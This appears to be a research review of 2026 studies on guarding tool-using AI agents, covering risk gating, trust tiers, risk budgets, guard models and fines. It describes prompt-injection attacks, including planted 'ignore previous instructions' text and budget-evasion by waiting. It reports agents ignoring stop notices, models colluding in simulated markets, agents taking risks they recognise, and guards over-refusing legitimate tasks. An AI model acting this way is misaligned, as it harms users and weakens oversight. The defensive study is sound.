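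Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use risk numbers to choose between different ways of doing a task. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, each tool comes with a description of what it needs and what it produces. Software searches for the cheapest chain of tools that reaches the goal, and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. In their experiments the cost is

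cost of a route = number of tool calls + λ × total risk points

A tool that only reads has 0 risk points, one that makes a reversible change has 1, and one that does something irreversible or visible to outsiders has 4. The risk weight λ (lambda) is the number of extra steps the developer will accept to avoid one risk point. Suppose one route deletes a file in a single call and another reaches the same goal in three harmless calls. The first route's total is 1 + 4λ and the second's is 3, so the software picks the harmless route when λ is above 0.5.

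A separate gate hides each risky tool until a trusted step has authorised its use, for instance by confirming an email's recipient. Iyer and Babu tried values of the weight λ from 0 to 4, and no injected call to a risky tool succeeded at any of them, so the protection came from the gate. The weight did affect how many tasks the agent completed. At 1 or above, it completed all of them. At 0.5 or below, it completed 89%, because the software kept choosing short, risky routes that the gate then closed.

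The researchers also tested seven commercially hosted models. Prompt injections led to a high-risk tool call in 25% of trials when the software didn't account for risk or authorisation, and in none with the full method. This protection fails if text from strangers can set the authorisation. The models were given a shorter list of tools but not the tools' costs, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have used that information.

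### Scores that recover and budgets that only shrink

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a score that agents earn through their track record. The score ranges from 0 to 100, is based on the agent's last 50 actions and places the agent in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
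| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation. To move up, its safety score must stay at least five points above the next tier's minimum for all 50 actions. It moves down immediately if its score falls too low or a filter detects an injection. The five-point margin keeps an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

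*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each run a single risk budget that only shrinks. The software subtracts the risk of each step and rejects any step whose estimated risk exceeds what is left. The agent can then try another action, but after several failed attempts the software ends the run with a standard safe answer.

| System | What uses up the allowance | What restores it |
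|---|---|---|
| FinHarness session score | Suspicious messages | Quiet turns, except after signs such as an invented approval code |
| AWS tiers | Poor or unsafe conduct | 50 good actions in a row |
| Irreversibility budget | Actions with lasting effects | The start of the next budget period |
| Pan and colleagues' budget | Any risky step | Nothing within the run |

The trust level in a label, which can only fall without an endorsement, behaves like the last of these.

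Letting a score or budget recover is reasonable only if the cause of the concern has gone away. A daily limit can refill if the company has dealt with the previous day's exposure overnight. A good record is evidence that an agent does its job well. But a planted instruction is still in the context after ten quiet turns, and the Trojan Hippo attack on agents' memory relies on such a wait. A risk score that fades with time can therefore fall while an injection is still a threat.

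A track record has a similar gap because it reflects how the agent handled its last 50 actions, and the agent may encounter the attacker's page on the next one. An agent in the top tier is just as vulnerable to prompt injection as it was on probation, and it can do far more damage. Tiers are better suited to catching an agent that has become unreliable after a change of model or instructions, which is one of the problems AWS describes. AWS reports no test results for the design.

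An attacker can also get around a budget that refills by waiting. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's attacker spread its actions over three budget periods, 72% of them went through. A budget that never refills prevents this within a run, but a long, legitimate task can use it up. The developer also has to decide where one run ends and the next begins, since each new run starts with a full budget. Pan and colleagues found that larger budgets let agents complete more tasks but also let more attacks through.

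### Choosing the numbers

Jia and colleagues set FinHarness's numbers by hand. They can defend the order (an injection phrase is worse than a large amount), but nothing in their data supports giving an invented approval code 0.70 rather than 0.60. Near a cut-off, a difference this small can change the result.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured what happens when prices are wrong. When the software charged half the correct amount, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, with no sign of trouble in the accounts. When it charged four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed business went through, but the company would notice this within a day and could correct it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend pricing too high when in doubt. Iyer and Babu similarly used the higher rating when two people disagreed about a tool's risk.

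The agent shouldn't set the risk scores for its own actions, since an agent compromised by prompt injection would label everything harmless. In the simulation, attackers who passed off non-refundable transfers as refundable exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. The proposed defence is a registry that determines each action's type from the tool and the request. If the type is unclear, the registry counts the highest matching score against the budget.

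### Risks with a common cause

Adding up charges assumes that losses are roughly independent. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a buying rush whose cause also made refunds harder to get. The average loss per order rose from 25% to 75% of its value, while the software kept charging 52%. The company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, although the recorded charges stayed safely below it. Raising the charge during the rush helped only if the software reacted almost immediately. In a rush of 50 time steps, a delay of five steps still left 39% of runs over the limit, and a delay of ten was no better than leaving the charge unchanged.

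Agents that read the same text are also likely to fail together. In AgentDojo runs where agents with different tasks read the same planted instruction, on average 84% took the same external action. If fifty copies of the triage agent open one poisoned bug report, counting them as fifty small, separate risks would badly underestimate the danger.

Harmless files can combine in a similar way to reveal a secret, as Cheng and colleagues point out. They suggest giving each file a small probability of belonging to the higher classification level, so that someone who reads many of them eventually uses about as much of their risk budget as reading the secret itself would.

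FinHarness's session score can't accumulate risk this way because it takes a maximum. Ten consecutive messages that each score 0.24 leave it at 0.24, just below the point where the agent gets a warning. Only the sum over the last five tool calls reflects the pattern, and it only triggers a check by the stronger judge.

### Averages that hide a warning

Most steps in a run are harmless, so an average risk score can be low even when one possible outcome is disastrous. Before each step, Pan and colleagues' software samples several possible results and scores the risk of each. Suppose nine of ten results score 0 and one scores 20, with 10 left in the budget. The average is 2, so a rule based on averages would allow the step. Their rule counts only the worst results, which gives 20 here, so it rejects the step.

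In a test with GPT-5.2 as the agent, switching back to the average raised the success rate of injections in tool results from 42% to 69%. The better measure helps, but 42% is still high, so the agent is not safe.

AWS's composite score has the same weakness. Safety counts for 20% of it, and the rest covers accuracy, consistency, compliance and efficiency. An agent with full marks on everything else and zero for safety would score 80 and qualify for the "trusted" tier. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it loses its tier whatever its total. Rejections by human operators also limit the safety score, so an agent that has 30% of its proposals rejected can't score above 70 for safety.

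A floor works only if the score it applies to isn't an average. If the safety score were the percentage of safe actions among the last 50, leaking one password would lower it only from 100 to 98.

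## How agents respond to refusals, reasons and warnings

A policy checker can send an agent a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, or only a warning. Several experiments from 2026 varied this message, but few kept everything else the same.

### A bare refusal or the rule behind it

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison between bare and explained refusals. Its checker, LeanGuard, compares each tool call with records that the agent can't alter, such as a shop's order database, using rules written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Suppose an agent tries to exchange an item before the customer has confirmed the exchange. A bare refusal reports only that the call did not run, while an explained refusal lists the rules that failed and adds a hint, here to ask the customer for confirmation. The checker applies the same rules in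 both cases.

Five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks from τ²-bench once with each kind of refusal. In τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company.

| | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions that the agent later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
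| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The agents repeated blocked calls less often when refusals came with explanations. The 2-billion-parameter model tried each blocked action about 1.9 times after refusals without explanations and 1.4 times after refusals with them. With explanations, the agents also more often met the missing condition and then repeated the call successfully, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

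The rise in completed tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Even if all 14 extra recoveries had led to completed tasks, they would have added only about one percentage point over 1,390 runs. Four of the five models completed more tasks with explanations, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The explanations probably didn't cause that drop, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare refusals, its run in the explanation condition was never refused, so it received no explanations.

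Fewer than one in ten blocked actions went through later, even with an explanation. This is partly appropriate, because some of the actions involved another customer's order or a ticket that nobody may cancel, and no further step would have made them acceptable.

Telling an agent exactly which permission it lacks doesn't help if nobody can grant it. In a second benchmark, DTap, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read records but not to change anything. The refusals came with explanations, yet completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% without the checker to 12.5% with it. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

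### Stopping the run or returning an assessment

A checker can also respond more harshly than with a refusal, by ending the whole run. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, compared this with letting the agent continue. They trained a guard model, TS-Guard, to read the history of a run and assess the next tool call before it happens. In one setup, based on the LlamaFirewall guardrail, a bad assessment stops the run. In the other, the agent receives the assessment and can propose something else. These are the results on AgentDojo, in per cent:

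| Agent | Response to a suspicious call | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 56.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o | Stop the run | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o | Return the assessment | 1.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 17.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Stop the run | 1.1 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Return the assessment | 1.8 | 42.7 |

Returning the assessment protected the agents almost as well as stopping them, and GPT-4o completed twice as many tasks. This makes sense because stopping a run abandons the user's legitimate task along with the instruction someone planted in the material. The comparison isn't perfect, since the setup that stops runs also has a separate filter for incoming text.

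The benefit depended on the quality of the assessments, since an agent that gets a false alarm may give up a call it needs. When Mou and colleagues replaced TS-Guard with two other guard models, GPT-4o completed 24.9% and 22.4% of the tasks, fewer than with no defence. In a separate test on recorded AgentDojo runs, these guards classified 61% and 71% of tool calls correctly, against 92% for TS-Guard.

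The same paper tests how much detail helps. One version of the agent received only a safety rating. Another also received a short analysis and judgements of whether the user's request was harmful and whether the call was linked to an injection. This test used two other benchmarks, Agent Security Bench (ASB) for injections and AgentHarm for harmful user requests. The figures are percentages for the Qwen agent.

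| What the agent received | Injections that succeeded | User's tasks completed | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.5 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| Rating only | 26.0 | 52.5 | 79.5 |
| Rating and explanation | 7.0 | 58.1 | 95.5 |

The rating alone accounted for most of the reduction in successful injections, and adding the explanation prevented almost three quarters of those that remained. Only the explanation raised the number of completed tasks. The most useful detail in it may be the link to an injection, because the agent can use it to identify which part of its context to disregard, but the test added all the details at once and so can't separate their effects. TS-Guard's training data included some ASB material, which probably made its explanations better on ASB than they would be elsewhere.

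### Proceed, revise or refuse

An agent warned that a plan is "unsafe" still has to work out whether to drop the whole task or only the planted part. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guard model to make this distinction. Their system, TRIAD, returns one of three decisions: "proceed" runs the call, "refuse" makes the agent decline the task, and "update" sends the plan back for revision.

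With each decision, the guard writes a short analysis of the user's goal, the agent's reasoning, the proposed action and any planted instructions. The agent may revise a plan up to three times. Of 1,885 plans the guard sent back, 93% needed only one revision before the guard reached a final decision.

On ASB, TRIAD reduced the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised task success from 28.45% to 68.60%. The four agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1. These averages include injections in the user's request, where an attacker can rarely place them. The next table covers only injections in tool results, where a malicious bug report would appear, and includes a version of TRIAD whose guard had no special training.

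| Guard (average of four agents, %) | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed | Runs in which the agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 41.5 | 3.6 |
| TRIAD, untrained guard | 5.4 | 26.5 | 53.2 |
| TRIAD, trained guard | 7.8 | 72.7 | 16.1 |

Both guards chose from the same three decisions and explained them in the same format. The untrained one chose "refuse" far too often, so its agents completed fewer tasks than agents with no protection. Adding a middle verdict therefore achieves little unless the guard uses it in the right cases. Slightly more attacks got past the trained guard than the untrained one. The attacks were crude, with planted text containing an instruction to ignore previous instructions, and a subtler attack might not produce such a clear case for revision.

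Sun and colleagues also retested ToolSafe on ASB. Against injections in tool results, it kept attack success at about 10% or below, but three agents refused in 41% to 92% of runs and completed only 10% to 16% of their tasks. ToolSafe's developers, Mou and colleagues, had reported task completion of 49% and 58% on the same benchmark.

The two groups used different agents and scoring rules, and ToolSafe requires agents to write tool calls in a text format that GPT-5.1 often fails to follow. But the format can't fully explain the different results. When TS-Guard ran inside TRIAD, which uses the models' normal format for tool calls, task completion still ranged from under 1% with Qwen3-32B to 52% with GPT-5.1. The effect of an assessment seems to depend heavily on the model that receives it, so ToolSafe's AgentDojo results may not carry over to other agents.

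With TRIAD, agents refused 12.5% to 19.3% of AgentHarm's legitimate requests, compared with at most 4% for unprotected agents. TRIAD also slowed the Qwen3-32B agent from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds per step. The experiments didn't include refusals without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the written explanations and how much from the guard's better decisions.

### Corrections for ordinary mistakes

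Many wrong tool calls happen without an attack. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 580 scenarios based on everyday work such as email, calendars and customer service. About two thirds are ordinary tasks, and the rest add complications such as error messages, incomplete data or planted instructions.

Naik and colleagues compared general safety instructions, given to the agent at the start, with specific corrections given when a tool call fails a check. Before each call, the software runs three checks for wrong or missing arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. If a check fails, the agent gets a correction, for example that a user ID is missing, and can try again up to twice. After that, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

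The corrections improved the scores of all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. The general instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points but made almost no difference to the strongest models (+0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and −0.3 for GPT-5.2 Pro). With corrections, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them and failed only 2 of the 429 it had passed.

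These results favour specific feedback, but the corrections also gave agents a second model's judgement, which general instructions can't do. That model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the scenarios and graded the answers, so its corrections may have steered agents towards answers it would grade well. However, people reviewed the scenarios, and they agreed with the grader in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

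A correction can't help with a mistake that the guard doesn't notice. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a Claude Sonnet 4.5 computer-use agent on 45 tasks with a tempting unsafe shortcut. In one, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the shortcut also deletes other browsing history. The guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave a reason whenever it blocked an action and allowed two retries.

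The agent completed 28 tasks safely both with and without the guard, while unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 with it. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. When Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested the same guard on single actions from tasks of this kind, it classified only half of them correctly, so better wording would hardly have changed the agent's results.

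### Warnings and safer alternatives

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker with four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. A call marked "warn" still runs, while one marked "review" goes to a person or a second policy. The checker can also suggest a safer version of a dangerous action. For instance, if an agent tries to let every user of a computer change a file, the checker suggests a setting that lets only the file's owner change it.

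AgentTrust gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios. After Yang updated the rules, it did so in 96.7% of a further 630. These figures measure the checker's accuracy, not whether an agent reads a warning, takes a suggestion or does anything different afterwards.

Sankar and colleagues went further and used software to prove that a suggested change would satisfy the rules. They searched for small edits to 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of an argument's value, and found permitted versions of 88 of them. Most of the successful edits sent a refund to the original payment method. The search usually took about two milliseconds.

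The agents never saw these edits, because the search ran after their tasks had ended. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had found the same edit by itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The edits were evidently sensible, but an agent that finds the right edit is probably also doing well on the rest of the task, so the figures don't measure how much a suggestion would have helped.

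Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that placing helpful advice beside a refusal can undermine the refusal, and that leaving the advice out largely restores the refusal's effect.

### Notices that nothing enforces

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested how agents respond to a notice that does not block them. A server showed a notice at login that asked automated agents to leave and report the notice to their operator. The task was harmless and only required checking free disk space.

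In a small first test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each left in all five runs, and the coding agent Claude Code left in both of its runs. Without the notice, every agent finished the task. Results varied more in a larger test with 20 runs per model. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always left, GPT-4o left in 15 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash left in 11. Llama-3.3-70B registered the notice in only three runs and ignored it each time. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

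#### A claim of authorisation

Munirathinam repeated the first test but added a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still left every time. Claude Code treated the server's notice as more authoritative than the claim in its instructions.

GPT-4o may well have made the better choice here, since the claim came from whoever set up the agent. But the planted paragraph in the bug-report example contains the same kind of claim, that a maintainer has approved the procedure. The result shows that a sentence can override a notice that no software enforces. It doesn't show how often a false claim in untrusted text would work, because Munirathinam didn't test that. LeanGuard avoids this problem because it accepts approval only from a trusted record that the user confirmed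 that exact action, and text in a tool result can't create such a record.

#### Milder notices

The server could also show a milder notice, either a request to slow down or a request to acknowledge a warning and continue. No agent left in the 176 runs with one of these notices, so the models clearly distinguished them from a request to leave. But no agent slowed down, and in 100 runs with the warning, no agent mentioned it to its operator.

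The first of these failures is weak evidence, because checking disk space often takes a single command, which leaves almost nothing to slow down. The failure to mention the warning is more worrying for anyone who wants an agent to tell its user about a risk. Software that sends the warning directly to the user would be more reliable.

#### Asking an agent to stop halfway

In another experiment, the agent received the notice to stop at once and report what it had done during a longer check of a server's memory, disk and running programs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the notice when it was part of a command's output. In all 20 runs where it came as a separate message in the conversation, they acknowledged it but still finished the job first.

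Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, even though the notice was in the command's output. This reverses the order from the login test, where GPT-4o-mini always complied and Gemini complied only about half the time. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will respond to one kind of notice from how it responds to another.

A model that ignores a notice in a command's output is not necessarily at fault, because the notice looks just like a prompt injection. Training a model to resist injections might well teach it to ignore such notices too. A policy checker should therefore send its signals as separate messages that tool results can't imitate. When the notice was sent this way, the two OpenAI models acknowledged it but did not obey it.

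Munirathinam also added a simple program that ended the run whenever the notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, while the agents stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120. But with such a program, anyone who can plant the notice in a tool result can also halt the agent's work.

### What to put in a refusal

The best-supported content for a refusal is the broken rule and the missing condition. Suppose the bug-report agent has read a public report and then tries to edit the code. It would help to tell the agent that code edits need trust level 1, that the run is at level 0 because of the report, and that a maintainer must endorse the edit. The agent can then ask for the endorsement or tell Ben what is missing, instead of trying the same edit again. If the checker flags a possible injection, it should identify the suspicious text so that the agent can continue with the rest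 of the task.

General safety instructions did little for strong models, and a rating with reasons helped more than one without. Based on what Lian and colleagues found, a refusal is better without further advice on finishing the task.

Most of these studies test reasons for a refusal, not warnings that an action will lead to a loss of privileges later. After a refusal, the agent has to repair one call, often by looking something up or asking the customer a question. A warning about lost privileges comes before anything has gone wrong, and the agent has to plan several steps ahead to use it. Prudentia and APPA give agents this kind of information, but their tests didn't isolate its effect. The gains from explained refusals are therefore only indirect evidence that agents would make good use of such warnings.

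## How models respond to prices and penalties

The software can state the cost of an action in the model's context, or a developer can subtract the cost from the model's reward during training. Trust signals normally work through the context, which leaves the model itself unchanged. If the checker warns that opening the bug report will remove the editing tool, for example, the next run starts without any memory of the warning. Training with a penalty changes the model, making it less likely to take the penalised action even without a warning.

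How a model responds to stated costs is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how it responds to training penalties, and vice versa. A model may respond sensibly to a price it has never seen because it can read and plan. A model that has learned in training to avoid one action may still ignore a stated price on another.

### Showing an agent its remaining budget

A running count of tool calls resembles a trust signal, and its effects are easier to measure. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web research agents separate limits on searches and page visits. Some agents had only the limits, while others also received a short note after every tool result with the number of calls used and left. The table shows averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

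| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| No count | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| No count | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| Count shown | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

The agent with the count did as well on 10 calls per tool as the other agent did on 100, and cost about a third less. At the higher limit, the count improved accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between repetitions, but improvements in all nine comparisons would be unlikely by chance.

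With a limit of 10, the agent that saw the count searched slightly more than the one that didn't, and opened nearly twice as many pages. Agents without a count stopped after about 14 searches even when the limit was 100, apparently because nothing indicated that they had searches left.

Showing an agent its remaining trust might also encourage the agent to use it up, which would be less welcome. An unused search is a missed opportunity, whereas an agent loses nothing by finishing its task at trust level 2. Telling the agent which actions it will lose after a read would be safer than telling it that it has "two levels left".

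The agents that saw the count also got a guide to using tools at different budget levels, and each note included an instruction to make the best use of what they had. As with Prudentia, it's therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the numbers.

Running out of searches also harms the agent's own answer. Losing a privilege harms the task only if the agent still needs that privilege, and a risk to somebody else may not harm the task at all. A model that works well under call limits therefore may not respond to these other consequences.

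### Threats and tips

Users have long tried to motivate models with invented rewards and punishments. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models with 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They asked each question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions. The additions included threats to punch the model or report it to HR, tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, and an email warning that a model without a perfect score would be shut down.

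None of the prompt variations had a meaningful overall effect. Each set of questions allowed 40 comparisons with the plain prompt. Five differences were statistically significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, while chance alone would produce about two in each set. Fourteen of the 15 involved two older Gemini Flash models. Accuracy on single questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, but there was no way to predict which questions would change.

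These results provide little evidence about whether agents will respond to a loss of trust. A threat can't give a model knowledge it lacks, and a model has no use for a trillion dollars. A policy checker, by contrast, actually removes the editing tool, which the agent may need.

In the experiment, the two Gemini models scored much lower on the engineering questions when they received the shutdown email, because they responded to it instead of answering. A dramatic trust signal could distract an agent in the same way, so stating the consequence plainly seems better.

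### Fines in simulated markets

In a simulated market, a fine can take away something the model is told to maximise. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets with two firms and two products. For each firm, a language model decided how much of each product to make. Higher total output lowered the price. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could still make more money by dividing the market so that each mostly sold one product.

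In one version, the firms had no rule against collusion. In another, their prompts banned it. In the last, a program looked for signs of market division and responded with warnings, then fines, then temporary suspension from the market. The fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Every round, the firms received a notice with their current status and the penalties they faced.

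| Result over 90 runs each | No rule | Written ban | Warnings, fines and suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, collusion was worse with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion for all six combinations of models.

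The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because the same firms also received warnings, regular notices and credits for good behaviour. Suspension was rare, with 12 cases compared with 427 fines, but the threat of it may have mattered. Even with the fines, the average run had almost five violations.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion by how concentrated each market was and how far each firm specialised, the same two measures the enforcement program used. A firm that learned to stay just under the program's thresholds would therefore look competitive even if it had found another way to collude. Profits fell, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines also lowered profits. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

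#### How large a fine has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which a firm that cares only about profit should stop colluding:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, S is the cost of the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding.

Suppose dividing the market raises a firm's profit from $800 to $1,000 a round, and the program detects the collusion half the time. A 35% fine costs $350, so the expected loss is $175, which is less than the $200 gain. A 75% fine raises the expected loss to $375, so colluding is no longer profitable.

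Small fines did little in another simulated market, described in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 7 billion parameters, set prices for both firms in the market. The price would be $1.47 under full competition and $1.93 under full collusion. The last column shows the firms' extra profit as a share of what full collusion would have earned them.

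| Instructions | Average price | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Maximise profit, with fines | $1.64 | 39% |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| Maximise profit, avoid collusion and avoid penalties | $1.96 | 21% |

A second copy of the model set the fines, which came to a few per cent of profits. With no fines, a firm earned about 27.4 per round, compared with 22.3 under full competition, so roughly 18% of its profit came from weaker competition. The fines were too small to cancel that gain. Together, the two experiments fit the condition above, although they also used different models and kinds of market.

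The instruction to avoid collusion led to higher prices for customers and lower profits for the firms, whose prices were now above the most profitable level. The paper attributes this to the extra text confusing a small model, and the larger GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better. The result does not show that rules make models collude.

Fines are well suited to markets because the goal is profit, which a fine directly reduces. But the triage agent's goal is to fix a bug, so losing a privilege matters only if the fix requires that privilege. If a planted paragraph causes the agent to email the passwords, a later penalty can't get them back.

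### Can a fine look like permission?

In people, a small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Gneezy and Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3 at the time, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled over the next few weeks and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in week 17. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine.

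Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have seen the staff's waiting as a favour, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or parents may not have known how the centre would respond to lateness, and the fine showed them that the worst consequence was 10 shekels.

Nobody appears to have shown the same effect in language models. The small fines in the pricing experiment didn't increase collusion. Prices were slightly higher when the firms were also instructed to avoid penalties, but the difference was well within the uncertainty of the results, and the firms weren't paying a penalty in exchange for a profitable violation.

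A proper test would give some agents a rule and others the same rule with a small fine, then remove the fine halfway through the run. Neither market experiment did this. Removing the fine would distinguish an agent that only weighs costs from one that has changed its view of the rule. The first should return to its earlier behaviour if the earlier rule still applies.

The second explanation seems more likely to apply to models, since a model learns a rule's consequences from the text it receives. If a checker reports that an email to an outsider "costs 10 trust points", the agent could reasonably infer that it may send the email if it has enough points. With APPA, the same kind of inference is correct for a bug report, because the agent is allowed to read the report in exchange for a lower label. A developer who wants to forbid an action should avoid wording that sounds like an offer.

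### Recognising a risk and avoiding it

A stated cost also has no effect if the model understands it but doesn't use it when choosing an action. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 risky situations in which another language model simulated the tools. Each situation appeared in three forms:

| Test | What the model had to do | Share passed, across nine models |
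|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether an action is risky, from a general description | More than 98% |
| Identification | Say whether a full record of an agent's actions is risky | 60–88% |
| Execution | Continue the task from just before the risky action, without causing a risk | 5–26% |

In one case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space. Models readily agree that deleting files without checking whether they matter is risky, but an agent given this task may do it anyway.

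The gap is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, passed 85% of the identification tests while GPT-4 passed 60%, but Llama may have scored well more because it readily answers "yes" than because it understands risk. The situations also came from runs in which agents had already done something risky, so the execution scores don't measure how often agents act unsafely in general.

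But the gap narrowed when safety guidelines were added to the agents' instructions, which suggests that the agents had knowledge they weren't using. The guidelines raised the execution score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 18% to 55% and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 16% to 69%. Llama-3.1-70B improved much less, from 5% to 17%.

Tang and colleagues then added a check before each action. The same model rewrote the situation in general terms, judged whether the proposed action was risky, and criticised it if so. The agent could then propose something else. With this check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 80%, DeepSeek-R1 78% and Llama-3.1-70B 45%. The models were better at criticising risky actions than at avoiding them. The check had little effect on how helpful the agents were.

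For trust signals, this favours designs that make the agent consider the cost separately, just before it acts. APPA holds back a call until the agent accepts the loss, and Prudentia requires its agent to write a plan before opening a variable. A line about trust levels at the start of a long conversation would be easier to overlook.

The newest model in these tests, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. The more capable models tested were just as likely as the others to recognise a risk and take it anyway. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers had done most of their safety training on conversations and little on tool use. If that was the cause, more safety training on agent tasks should narrow the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it, so current models may well do better, though these results can't show by how much.

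### How a penalty works in training

In training, a developer can include a cost in the score that the model learns to maximise. A common method sets a limit on the average cost and uses this objective:

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − allowed cost)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. The training software adjusts it as the model learns:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − allowed cost)

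If the model goes over the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for violations. λ falls when the model stays under the limit, but never below zero.

Suppose that an agent has ten opportunities to take a forbidden shortcut in every 100 training tasks. The shortcuts would earn it 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 extra points. The developer allows two shortcuts per 100 tasks and uses a step size of 0.5. For simplicity, assume that the agent fully adapts to each new price λ, so it takes every shortcut worth more than λ.

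| Training round | λ | Shortcuts taken | Number over the limit | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | +4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed penalty of 4 would have left the agent at six shortcuts permanently, because each of those six earns a reward greater than 4. To fix the penalty at 8 from the start, the developer would have needed to know the reward for every shortcut in advance. If those rewards later doubled, six shortcuts would again earn more than 8. An adjustable multiplier would rise in response, as long as training continued.

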